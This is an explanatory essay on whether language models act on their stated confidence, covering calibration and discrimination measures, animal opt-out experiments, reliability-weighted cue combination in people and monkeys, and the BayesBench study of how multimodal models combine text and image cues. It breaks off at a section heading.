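# Testing Whether Language Models Use Their Stated Uncertainty: Cue Combination, Source Invariance and Consistency Across Tasks

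## Stated confidence, calibration and use

When a user asks a large language model how likely its answer is to be correct, the model can reply with a number or a phrase, such as "70%" or "fairly sure". This reply is its stated confidence. Most research on stated confidence has compared it with accuracy. A separate question is whether stated confidence, or the internal state that produces it, also governs what the model does next. This matters in practice because developers increasingly let a software agent act alone when its stated confidence is high and call in a person when it is low (Joshi, 2026, *Confident at the moment of action*).

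Take a model that answers a history question and puts its chance of being right at 60%. It then gets an offer. If it keeps the answer, it earns 1 point for being right and 0 for being wrong; if it withdraws the answer, it earns 0.9 of a point for certain. The model keeps the answer. By its own figure that was a poor choice. Write c for the confidence and s for the sure reward. Answering earns c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0 = c points on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score answers when c exceeds s and declines when c falls below s. Here c is 0.6 and s is 0.9. Keeping the answer would have been the best choice only for a model more than 90% sure, and that is the model's implied confidence: the probability of being correct that would make the observed choice the best one. (The inference assumes that the agent cares only about its average score. One with a taste for gambling might keep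 the answer at a lower c.)

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with heavy penalties for wrong answers and the option to decline. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from August 2025, stated 67% confidence on average, well below the level needed to justify answering under those penalties. Like the other models in the study, it still answered almost every question.

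Such a case mixes up three properties of a confidence figure. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the figure separates right answers from wrong ones. Downstream use is the influence of the figure, or of the state behind it, on a later answer or action. A model can do well on calibration and discrimination but show no downstream use. Suppose it answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence on half and 60% on the other half, and can then decline any question for a guaranteed 0.75 of a point.

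| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Points if it answers them all | Points if it declines them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |

The stated confidence figures match the accuracy exactly, and the higher figure goes with the more accurate group of answers. A model that follows the figures answers the first group, declines the second and scores 82.5. A model that answers everything scores 75, the same as if it declined everything or, on average, tossed a coin for each question. Ignoring the figures does not change the model's calibration or discrimination, because both depend only on the figures and the answers, so a user could not tell from either measure that the model ignores its own estimate.

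A model can also act in line with stated beliefs that are badly calibrated. Joshi had models play a chess variant in which each side can secretly pass royal status from one piece to another and wins by capturing the enemy's royal piece. Each turn, the model gave a move and the probability that each enemy piece it suspected was royal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given at least even odds of being royal, and it was right once. The captures were consistent with its stated beliefs, but those beliefs were nearly always wrong. Captures are an unfavourable sample, since the pieces a player can capture are less likely than others to be royal, but one in 62 is still far below the stated odds of at least one in two.

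### How researchers obtain a confidence figure

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to get because the prompt just asks for it, but the way of asking varies. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model its own earlier answer in a separate prompt and had it choose one of ten grades, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. A prompt can also ask for confidence before the model attempts a task, which is when an agent has to decide whether to take it on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports three experiments with such advance estimates. The models were consistently overconfident, but they distinguished the tasks they could do from those they could not better than chance.

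Researchers can also measure confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model to report it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a question with four numbered options, a researcher can read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" where the answer is due and take the chosen option's share as the confidence. For open questions, researchers can use a method called P(true), in which the model writes an answer, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "true" and "false". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token probabilities consistently separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated figures do.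 However, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the stated figure is the only confidence measure available for many widely deployed models.

A third method asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and treats the agreement among the answers as confidence. Nine matching answers out of ten suggest more certainty than four. Steyvers and Peters note a parallel with a theory of human confidence, which holds that the more the candidate answers that come to mind agree, the surer a person feels.

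Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree about the same answer, so a result based on one measure may not hold for another. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at picking out correct answers, but adding it to token probabilities improved predictions of when a model would decline a question.

### Scoring the figure

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The model in the table has an ECE of zero. In the high-penalty trials of Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.58, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. Its stated confidence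 was poorly calibrated and its behaviour did not follow it, so GPT-5-mini is not a clean example of a model failing to use well-calibrated confidence.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means perfect separation. In the table, the correct answer has higher confidence in 48% of such pairs and the two tie in 44%, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. Steyvers and Peters report 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions, and call the separation modest.

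Good calibration does not guarantee a good AUROC, or vice versa. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly between correct and wrong answers but is very badly calibrated. A model that stated 75% on every question in the table would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling all the stated confidences, but this keeps their order the same and so does not change AUROC.

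AUROC is also flawed because it rises with skill at the task. An easier task gives a model more evidence, which makes its right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. Psychologists correct for this by comparing two quantities on the same scale. d′ measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of stimulus, and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ is 1, the ratings reflect all the evidence that went into the answers. Servajean and Servajean computed this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and found values from about 0.65 to about 0.90. AUROC closely followed d′ across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.9, and in one comparison it ranked two models in the opposite order from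 the ratio.

Steyvers and Peters report that people and models both tend to be overconfident on the same task, and that their confidence ratings can be about equally informative about accuracy. Training improves both. The paper stresses differences in how the judgments are formed. Psychologists usually suppose that a person evaluates the evidence behind a decision a second time, separately, while a language model may not do this unless prompted. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), adds that people revise their confidence after finding out how they did, while models struggle to. In some studies in the survey, proprietary models do better than people, for instance at predicting American football results, but these studies tend to use fewer than fifty examples.

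### Monitoring, control and the opt-out test

Psychologists divide metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking, into monitoring, which is assessing one's own performance, and control, which is acting on that assessment. Calibration and AUROC measure monitoring. A system can be designed to link the two. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes how Watson, the IBM machine that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to press the buzzer. A language model has no such rule unless it happens to learn one in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that models often fail to adapt their behaviour even when they hold information that predicts their success. Models do show some control, though. When Servajean and Servajean stated in the prompt that one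 of two possible answers was risky, all three models they tested generally needed more evidence before giving that answer.

Animals cannot state a confidence, so researchers have always had to study whether animals use their uncertainty to control what they do. Their main tool is the opt-out test, in which the subject may decline a trial, usually for a smaller but certain reward. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes in detail an early version from 1995 with a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. Natua gave one response for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third response earned no direct reward but replaced the trial with an easy one. His threshold for telling the tones apart was about 2,080 hertz, only 20 hertz below the high tone. He used the third response most at around 2,085 hertz, where he was likely to err. On the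 same tones he swam slowly and waggled his head. Observers who did not know the pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with his use of the third response.

Critics replied that the dolphin could have done all this without assessing anything. Natua had made errors on tones near the threshold and earned few fish for them. Ordinary associative learning could have taught him to avoid those sounds, in which case the third response was a reaction to a stimulus and had nothing to do with doubt. Several researchers built mathematical models to show that reward history alone could reproduce the pattern. Smith and colleagues answered that such models would fit a person who reports conscious doubt equally well, and that a tone about a ninth of a semitone below the high one is hardly distinct enough for an animal to learn to avoid. Both points seem fair, but they show only that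 we don't have to accept the associative account.

Later experiments gave stronger evidence on this question by removing associations the animal could have relied on. Some delayed all rewards until the end of a block of trials, so that no single stimulus had its own consequence. Others checked whether the opt-out response carried over to new tasks. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) finds a consensus that simple association cannot fully explain the results in great apes and some macaques. The question is still open for capuchin monkeys.

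*Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) has the neatest control. Two rhesus monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its overall direction with an eye movement. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together or the display was shorter. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished, and choosing it guaranteed about 80% of the reward for a correct answer. By the expected-reward rule, a monkey should decline this sure target only when it is more than about 80% sure of the direction, or slightly surer because errors also led to a short time-out. An associative account can explain why the monkeys chose the sure target more often after weak or brief motion. It has more trouble explaining why, when they declined the target, they were more accurate than on trials of the same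 difficulty where it never appeared.

At each level of difficulty, accuracy rose on the trials the monkeys did not decline, so they were declining the ones they were more likely to get wrong. If they had opted out based on how the display looked, the declined trials would have been a random sample of that level, and accuracy on the rest would not have changed. Accuracy also rose when the experimenters replayed identical dot patterns, where nothing on the screen could have told the monkeys which trials to decline. Recordings from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex supported the same conclusion. When activity settled midway between the levels for the two directions before the sure target appeared, a monkey was more likely to choose that target.

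The associative objection applies almost unchanged to language models. A model that declines a question about an obscure award may have learned in training to refuse questions of that type. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this by measuring how hard each question was across many shuffled orderings of its options, along with features of its wording and topic. The model's confidence on the single ordering it was shown still predicted whether it would decline, with an effect roughly ten times that of the other measures.

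An opt-out result that holds up under such controls shows that some internal signal guides a choice in a familiar setting, but not that the signal represents uncertainty as such. Research on perception has three more demanding tests for that. Cue combination tests whether an observer with two pieces of evidence about the same quantity gives more weight to the more reliable one. Source invariance tests whether an observer responds the same way when it is equally unsure for different reasons, such as blur and darkness. Task transfer tests whether an observer uses its uncertainty correctly in a new task without relearning what to do at each level of uncertainty.

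## How people and animals combine cues by reliability

A person holding a box can judge its width by eye and by hand, and these two judgments, or cues, will usually differ a little. A cue's variance is the average squared size of its random errors, and its reliability is the inverse of that variance. An observer should give more weight to the more reliable cue, and a short calculation shows how much more.

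### The weighting rule

Suppose sight and touch give readings x₁ and x₂ of the width. Both cues are unbiased, so they are right on average, and their errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The observer takes a weighted average, wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂. The weights add up to 1, so the average is unbiased for any w, and only its variance V depends on the choice:

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

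There is no further term because the errors are independent; cues with correlated errors need different weights. V is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when 2wσ₁² = 2(1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. With these weights, the variance of the estimate is

V = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

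This variance is σ₁² times a fraction smaller than 1, and also σ₂² times such a fraction, so the combined estimate varies less than either cue alone. Its reliability is the sum of the two cues' reliabilities. If the observer has no prior expectation about the width, the weighted average is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the width that makes the two readings most probable.

Suppose sight gives an estimate of 10 cm with a standard deviation (SD, the square root of the variance) of 1 cm, and touch gives 12 cm with an SD of 2 cm. The variances are 1 and 4 and the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm, with a variance of 0.8 and an SD of about 0.89 cm. An observer who took the plain average would estimate 11 cm with an SD of 1.12 cm, which is less precise than using sight alone.

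Even with the right weights, combining the cues here lowers the SD by only about 11% compared with sight alone, which is hard to detect in noisy behaviour. The reduction is largest when the cues are equally reliable. Combining them then halves the variance and lowers the SD by 29%.

### Sight and touch

To test the rule, an experimenter first measures how much a person's judgments vary with each cue alone. Those variances fully determine the predicted weights. The experimenter then presents both cues with a small conflict between them, because if sight and touch both indicate 10 cm, any weights give an estimate of 10 cm. Finally, the experimenter makes one cue less reliable and checks whether the weights shift as predicted.

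Marc Ernst and Martin Banks applied this design to sight and touch in 2002. Four people judged the height of a virtual bar that averaged 55 mm. They saw the bar as a pattern of dots in stereoscopic depth and felt it between finger and thumb through two force-feedback devices. A mirror hid the hand from view. On each trial, they saw and felt two bars, one after the other, for a second each, and reported which was taller. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by randomly shifting the dots in depth, using four levels of noise from none to severe.

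They measured precision as a threshold, the difference in height at which a person picked the taller bar 84% of the time. The threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height with touch alone. With sight alone, it was about 4% on the clean display and 20% on the noisiest. Thresholds are proportional to SDs, so they can replace SDs in the rule. Sight should therefore get a weight of about 0.82 on the clean display and about 0.15 on the noisiest.

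In the trials with both senses, the seen and felt heights of one bar differed by up to 6 mm, while those of the other bar matched. For example, if a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, and a person judges it to be as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, sight has a weight of (57 − 52)/(58 − 52), or about 0.83. Ernst and Banks found that the weight of sight fell as the visual noise rose. The measured weights and the thresholds with both senses were close to the predictions.

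Some details of the design make the result more convincing. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have set their weights within the second that each bar was present. They got no feedback, so they could not have learned during the experiment which weights worked best. None of them noticed the conflicts, which makes a deliberate strategy unlikely.

The result also explains an older finding known as visual capture. People who grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look rectangular perceived a rectangle. Under the weighting rule, vision dominates touch only because it is usually more precise. On the noisiest visual display, touch dominated instead.

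Ernst and Banks pointed out that the rule has a limit. In their experiment, sight and touch never disagreed by more than 11% of the bar's height. If the two senses disagree badly, one of them is probably wrong or concerns a different object, and a sensible observer would discount it. The weights then depend on the size of the disagreement as well as on the variances.

### Self-motion in monkeys

Monkeys combine cues about their own movement in a similar way. When an animal moves forward, it sees the scene stream outwards, which is called optic flow, and the vestibular organs of its inner ear sense the acceleration of its head. *Visual–Vestibular Integration for Self-Motion Perception* (2012), a review by a group that ran many of these experiments, describes a 2008 study by Gu and colleagues. Two monkeys experienced forward motion that drifted slightly left or right, and looked at one of two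 targets to report which. The experimenters moved the monkeys' bodies, simulated the movement with optic flow, or did both at once.

Gu and colleagues adjusted the coherence of the optic flow, which controls how clearly its dots signal a direction, until the two cues were about equally reliable, which is when the predicted gain is largest. One monkey had a threshold of 3.5° with vestibular cues alone and 3.6° with vision alone. The rule predicts a threshold of about 2.5° with the two together, and the monkey's was 2.3°. Both animals had significantly lower thresholds with two cues than with either one, and these thresholds were close to the predicted values.

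Matching the cues makes the gain in precision easy to see but is a weak test of the weights, because the plain average of two equally reliable cues is already optimal. Testing the weights requires making one cue more reliable than the other. *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity*, a more recent review, reports that observers in such experiments shift their weights, relying more on vestibular signals when the optic flow is unreliable and more on vision when it is clear. In 2009, Fetsch and colleagues also found near-optimal gains in people's precision in a similar heading task.

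Single neurons in the monkeys' brains show a comparable shift. *Visual–Vestibular Integration for Self-Motion Perception* describes work by Morgan and colleagues on MSTd, an area of visual cortex where many neurons respond to both optic flow and physical movement. The researchers presented all 64 pairings of eight visual and eight vestibular directions. A weighted sum of a neuron's responses to the separate cues accounted for about 90% of the variation in its response to the pair. When they cut the coherence of the optic flow from 100% to 50%, the average visual weight fell and the average vestibular weight rose. For most neurons, though, letting the weights change with coherence improved the fit only modestly.

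Some of these neurons respond most strongly to the same direction of movement in both cues, and others to opposite directions. During the heading task, the first group became more sensitive when both cues were present, by about as much as the rule predicts. Their firing also predicted which side the monkey would choose, even after the researchers removed the effect of the actual heading. The second group became less sensitive, and their firing had no significant relation to the choice. The monkeys therefore seem to have relied on the neurons that became more sensitive with both cues.

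### Departures from the rule

In other experiments, people weight the cues as predicted but don't gain the predicted precision. Serwe, Drewing and Trommershäuser (2009) had people judge a direction from noisy visual and bodily cues. The average judgment matched the predicted weights, but judgments with two cues were no more reliable than judgments with one. The researchers proposed that people used only one cue on each trial and picked the more reliable cue more often.

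The earlier example shows why averages alone cannot reveal this. Suppose an experimenter sets the seen width at 10 cm and the felt width at 12 cm, with SDs of 1 and 2 cm as before, and collects many judgments.

| Strategy | Average judgment | SD of judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Always use sight | 10 cm | 1.00 cm |
| Take the plain average | 11 cm | 1.12 cm |
| Use sight on 80% of trials and touch on 20% | 10.4 cm | 1.50 cm |
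| Weight the cues by reliability | 10.4 cm | 0.89 cm |

An observer who switches between two cues, choosing each in proportion to its reliability, gives the same average judgment as one who weights the cues by reliability. Both strategies would look optimal in an experiment that measured only the weights. Only the spread of the judgments distinguishes them, because switching has exactly twice the variance of the weighted average even when the cues don't conflict. The fall in thresholds that Ernst and Banks found therefore matters as much as the weights they measured.

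Most experiments use cues that people have practised, often with plenty of feedback. The 2025 preprint *Behavioural and neuronal insights into multisensory combination of unpracticed cues* describes an online experiment on how large and varied groups of people combine unfamiliar cues with very little feedback. The cues were the direction of visual motion, the position of something seen and the position of a sound. People combined two visual cues almost optimally. When they had a visual cue and a sound, they mostly followed one, usually the more reliable one, and ignored the other. Strategies also varied with age and with self-reported ADHD or autism.

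The researchers then electrically stimulated monkeys' brains while the animals judged visual motion. The monkeys combined the effect of stimulating visual cortex with what they saw, whereas stimulating prefrontal cortex made them more likely to follow only one source. The preprint suggests that the brain uses different circuits to combine cues within one sense and across senses. Following the more reliable cue requires some sensitivity to reliability, but it misses the gain in precision that comes from averaging.

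In *The case against full probability distributions in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2017) cites many studies in which people gave one cue more weight than its reliability justified. But some apparent failures to combine cues optimally may come from how researchers measure performance. If people can answer whenever they like, they may use the extra information from a second cue to answer sooner rather than more accurately, and comparing thresholds won't reveal that benefit. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, behaviour looked suboptimal by the usual measure but fitted a model that makes the best use of evidence across both cues and time.

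### From optimal weights to represented uncertainty

Many researchers have taken near-optimal weighting as evidence that the brain represents probability distributions. The optimal rule comes from probability theory and uses each cue's variance, so they argue that the brains of people who follow it must hold something like a distribution over possible widths for each cue.

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, reject this inference. They argue that almost any behaviour fits some probabilistic model, because a researcher who can freely choose the observer's assumptions can nearly always find a set that makes the behaviour count as correct inference. They call this problem model indeterminacy. For example, the average of ten measurements of a car's speed is the most probable speed for an observer who assumes Gaussian errors. Someone who estimates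 the speed by averaging is therefore doing probabilistic inference under that model, even though they do not seem to be using probability at all.

Many systems work by minimising a penalty, such as the squared distance between an estimate and a measurement. For nearly any penalty L, one can define a probability proportional to exp(−L), so that the estimate with the smallest penalty has the highest probability. Nearly any system that optimises something can therefore be described in probabilistic terms, whether or not it represents probabilities.

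Cue combination is a case of this. Take the box again, and give each possible width x a penalty for its distance from each reading, scaled by the variance of the cue:

(x − 10)²/2 + (x − 12)²/8

The sum is smallest where (x − 10) + (x − 12)/4 = 0, which gives x = 10.4 cm. An observer who applies Bayes' rule with no prior expectation instead multiplies two Gaussian likelihoods and finds the product's peak. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the peak is also at 10.4 cm. Lippl and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from the weights whether an observer combines probabilities or adds two objective functions (quantities that a system maximises or minimises).

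Correctly predicting how people combine cues does not favour either account, because both give the same prediction. Ernst and Banks measured each sense alone and predicted what people would do with both. A defender of the probabilistic account could argue that this did more than fit a model after the fact, since the prediction could have failed. Lippl and colleagues accept that such a prediction is testable. But under the other account, someone who knows the penalty for sight and the penalty for touch can make the same prediction by adding them.

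This reply seems right to me only in part if it is read as making the weights uninformative, and the formula shows why.

The penalty for touch is divided by 8 and the penalty for sight by 2 because touch has four times the variance of sight. If the display gets noisier, the divisor for sight has to grow, or the estimate will stay too close to what the person sees. An observer who adds penalties therefore still needs some quantity that changes with reliability.

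Others have tried to defend the inference by limiting the assumptions researchers may attribute to the observer. On this view, an observer represents probabilities only if its behaviour matches that of an ideal observer, a model that makes the best use of the available information under the true statistics of the task. Researchers then cannot pick convenient assumptions, and the criterion suits laboratory tasks in which the experimenter controls the noise.

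Lippl and colleagues object that optimal behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning with probabilities. A pedestrian who has only crossed city streets may expect slow cars and misjudge the traffic on a country road, but can still be reasoning with probabilities from a wrong assumption about speed. Statisticians, similarly, routinely use models that they know to be wrong. The classic arguments for probability theory require beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not accurate. Optimal behaviour is not sufficient because a flexible enough learner can acquire the best response to every input by practice, without representing a distribution.

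The second objection is more serious for an experiment that finds optimal weights. Ernst and Banks's participants received no feedback, so they could not have learned the weights during the experiment, but they could have learned them earlier, over a lifetime of looking at objects while handling them. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) argues formally that the best action is a function of what the observer senses, so a system can compute it directly, with no intermediate step that corresponds to a probability distribution.

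According to Koblinger and colleagues, a system that takes such a shortcut has to learn a new direct mapping for every combination of cues, while a system that represents the uncertainty of each cue can combine cues it has never encountered together. Unfamiliar pairs of cues are therefore better than familiar ones for telling the two systems apart. The results of the 2025 preprint are mixed. People combined unfamiliar visual cues well, as a reusable representation of uncertainty would allow, but mostly failed to combine sight with sound. The visual result is not decisive, because people have long experience of combining visual cues in general.

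Rahnev asks how much of a distribution the brain would need in order to follow the rule, and finds that it needs very little. Consider someone judging the direction of a moving bar. The stage of the brain that makes the decision might receive:

- only a best guess, such as 70°;
- a best guess plus indirect signs of accuracy, such as how long the decision took or how attentive the person was;
- a best guess plus the strength of the evidence for it, such as the activity of the neurons that prefer 70°;
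- a best guess plus a measure of spread, such as 70° ± 30°;
- a full distribution over all directions.

Near-optimal cue combination rules out only the theory that the brain represents a best guess and nothing else. The weighting rule uses just a mean and a variance, so a best guess with a spread is enough. Strength of evidence can also provide the weights, because a Gaussian curve with a fixed area is taller when it is narrower, so its SD can be calculated from its height. Decision time or attention might occasionally produce near-optimal weights too, if they happen to track accuracy closely. To show that the brain uses a full distribution, Rahnev proposes experiments in which the evidence has two or three separate peaks, or in which people choose among more than two discrete options.

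Rahnev also treats the many cases of suboptimal weighting as evidence against full distributions, arguing that a brain with complete information should use it properly. This argument is weaker, because an observer with a full distribution can still go wrong by making a false assumption, as the pedestrian example shows. Rahnev responds by asking why the brain would represent full distributions at all if it often fails to use them well. It is reasonable to doubt that they would be worth representing, but that doubt is not evidence that the brain lacks them.

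The brain may not have to calculate a variance to weight cues by reliability. Ernst and Banks suggested a mechanism in which one group of neurons responds to seen height and another to felt height, with each neuron preferring a particular value. Activity among the visual neurons peaks sharply when the display is clear and spreads out when it is noisy. If the brain multiplies the two groups' patterns of activity point by point, the peak of the product lies closer to the peak of the sharper pattern, so the more reliable cue automatically gets more weight. *Visual–Vestibular Integration for Self-Motion Perception* describes a related theory in which neurons only add their inputs. This produces the right shifts in behaviour as long as the neurons' firing varies roughly like a Poisson process, in which random events occur independently at a given average rate.

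Lippl and colleagues warn that treating the spread of activity in these models as itself a representation of uncertainty can make the definition too broad. An outside observer who knows how a neuron behaves can work out a probability distribution from almost any firing rate, and if that were enough, every representation in the brain would be probabilistic. For a claim about representation to be testable, the rest of the brain has to use the activity in a way that other accounts would not predict. They propose testing whether the same uncertainty also guides behaviour in a new task.

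Passing the cue-combination test shows that an observer is sensitive to reliability. When one cue gets worse, something in the observer changes and reduces that cue's influence. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, this happened within a second and without feedback. An observer with fixed weights, or with only a best guess from each sense, could not do this. The quantity responsible could be a variance, the strength of the evidence or the visible noise in the display, since any of these would lead the observer to give sight less weight when the dots are more scattered.

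## How language models combine text and images

Many language models accept images as well as text. An experimenter can show such a model a line with a marker on it, describe the marker's position in words, and ask where the marker is. The picture and the description are two cues to the same quantity, as sight and touch were in Ernst and Banks's experiment. The rest of their procedure also seems to apply to models, though differences between models and animals affect every step.

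### What changes without separate senses

Researchers who study people can usually assume that errors in different cues are uncorrelated, although *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* notes that this may not always be true. Eyes and hands, for example, are separate organs, and most of the noise in one has little to do with the noise in the other. A vision-language model, by contrast, converts the image into tokens and processes them in the same network as the words, so each can affect how the model processes the other. The same network also answers when given each cue alone. If it tends to pick round numbers or misunderstands the question, both answers may be wrong in the same direction.

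Text also differs from the senses because it can include the exact answer. If the prompt puts the marker at 0.43, the model can copy the number without error. The text estimate then has zero variance, and the weighting rule gives it all the weight. To test how the model combines text with an image, the experimenter has to make the text imprecise, for example by giving a range, or make the model estimate the value from the text, for example by drawing the line in typed characters.

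The third difference is why answers vary. A person's judgments vary because of noise in the nervous system, which an experimenter cannot switch off. A model's answers vary partly because of the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so it gives almost the same answer each time a prompt is repeated, and any cue looks perfectly reliable. At a higher temperature, the same cue looks less reliable, although the model has the same information. A better measure of reliability is how far the answers fall from the truth across many different stimuli. By this measure, a model that answers 0.5 for every picture is unreliable, even though its answers never vary.

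### Optimal weights when errors are correlated

Suppose the errors of two cues have a correlation r. The variance of their weighted average then has a third term:

V = w₁²σ₁² + (1 − w₁)²σ₂² + 2w₁(1 − w₁)rσ₁σ₂

Setting the slope to zero, as before, gives the best weight for the first cue:

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

When r = 0, this formula reduces to the earlier rule. In the box example, the SD is 1 cm for sight and 2 cm for touch. If r is 0.5, the numerator is 4 − 1 = 3 and the denominator is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, so sight gets a weight of 1 and touch gets a weight of 0.

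| Correlation of errors | Weight of sight | Weight of touch | SD of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 cm |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.97 cm |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 cm |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.89 cm |

The weaker cue's best weight is zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller SD to the larger, here 1/2, and negative when the correlation is higher. At a correlation of 0.8, the two readings tend to err in the same direction, with touch erring by more. If sight gives 10 cm and touch gives 12 cm, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is 9.3 cm.

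Economists face the same problem when they combine forecasts. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang found that negative weights emerge when highly correlated forecasts have similar variances. Weights estimated in that situation vary a lot, and setting the negative ones to zero reduces that variation. An observer who drops the weaker of two correlated cues may therefore be behaving sensibly. Likewise, a model that ignores an image when it also has a description has not necessarily failed the test. An experimenter can only tell by measuring how the model's errors on the two cues are related.

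### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, adapted the perceptual design to nine models and called the result BayesBench. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o, Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, Mistral 24B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Phi 4 Multimodal and Gemma 3 4B, all of them well behind the models of late 2026. They did four estimation tasks:

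- the position of a marker on a line, from 0 to 1;
- the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one;
- the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path through a maze;
- the duration of a conversation, judged from its transcript.

The first three tasks had a text version and an image version, and the models saw the text alone, the image alone, or both. In the text version, the lines were drawn with typed characters and the maze was a detailed description of the path. Each task had sessions with short, medium and long stimuli, and each prompt included some earlier trials with the model's own answers. Ma and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and told the models to give a number without reasoning. GPT-5 Mini's reasoning can't be switched off, so they set it to the lowest level. In some conditions they blurred the images, either by a constant amount or by an amount that increased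 during the session.

The researchers scored accuracy by dividing a model's root-mean-square error by that of a guesser that always answers with the middle of the range. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the model did no better than the guesser. To judge how well a model combined its cues, they compared its error with that of two reference combiners, which they calculated from the model's answers to each cue alone.

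One reference combiner weights the text answer and the image answer by the inverse of their variances, without using the true values. It has the weakness described above: if a model always gave the same answer to images, the combiner would put all the weight on the image answer. The other, which Ma and colleagues call the oracle, uses the true values. It first corrects any consistent offset or stretch in each set of answers, then sets the weights from the variances of the remaining errors and the correlation between them. For two cues this is the formula for correlated errors, so the oracle allows for both answers coming from one network.

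Most models did better with text than with images, except in the maze task, where the text was long and complicated. GPT-5 Mini did better with text even there. Its error score was 0.01 on the maze text, probably because its remaining reasoning let it work out the distance, and 0.2 on the maze images, which was still the lowest of the nine models. If its errors on the two were independent, the best weight for the image was 0.01²/(0.01² + 0.2²), or about a quarter of 1%. Even a weight of 10% would have more than doubled its error, from 0.01 to about 0.022. Given both inputs, GPT-5 Mini still shifted its answers towards what it read from the image, and it did worse than the reference combiners.

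This is a failure of weighting that correlated errors cannot explain. Any positive correlation lowers the best weight for the weaker cue, and a correlation above 0.05 would have made that weight negative here. The case is also unusual because the model could solve one source exactly and only estimate the other, whereas people in cue-combination experiments rarely have an exact source.

By contrast, Llama-4 Maverick did better with both inputs than with either one in all three tasks, and its error was lower than that of the reference combiners. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gained from the second input in two of the three tasks. A model can beat the oracle because the oracle is only the best linear, unbiased way to combine two finished answers. A model that has the text and the image together can, for example, use the description to find the relevant part of the picture. Ma and colleagues found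 that a random forest, a statistical model that can capture non-linear patterns, predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers from its single-cue answers better than any weighted average did.

They suggest that the model is more efficient than some biological systems, including people. That claim seems too strong. The result shows that the single-cue answers do not contain everything the model can get from the two inputs together, so the benchmark is easier to beat than in an experiment on sight and touch.

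The best evidence of reliability weighting in BayesBench comes from blurred images. In the line-ratio task, many of the models gave the image less weight when it was blurred and the text stayed the same, as the rule requires.

### The Bayesian Consistency Score

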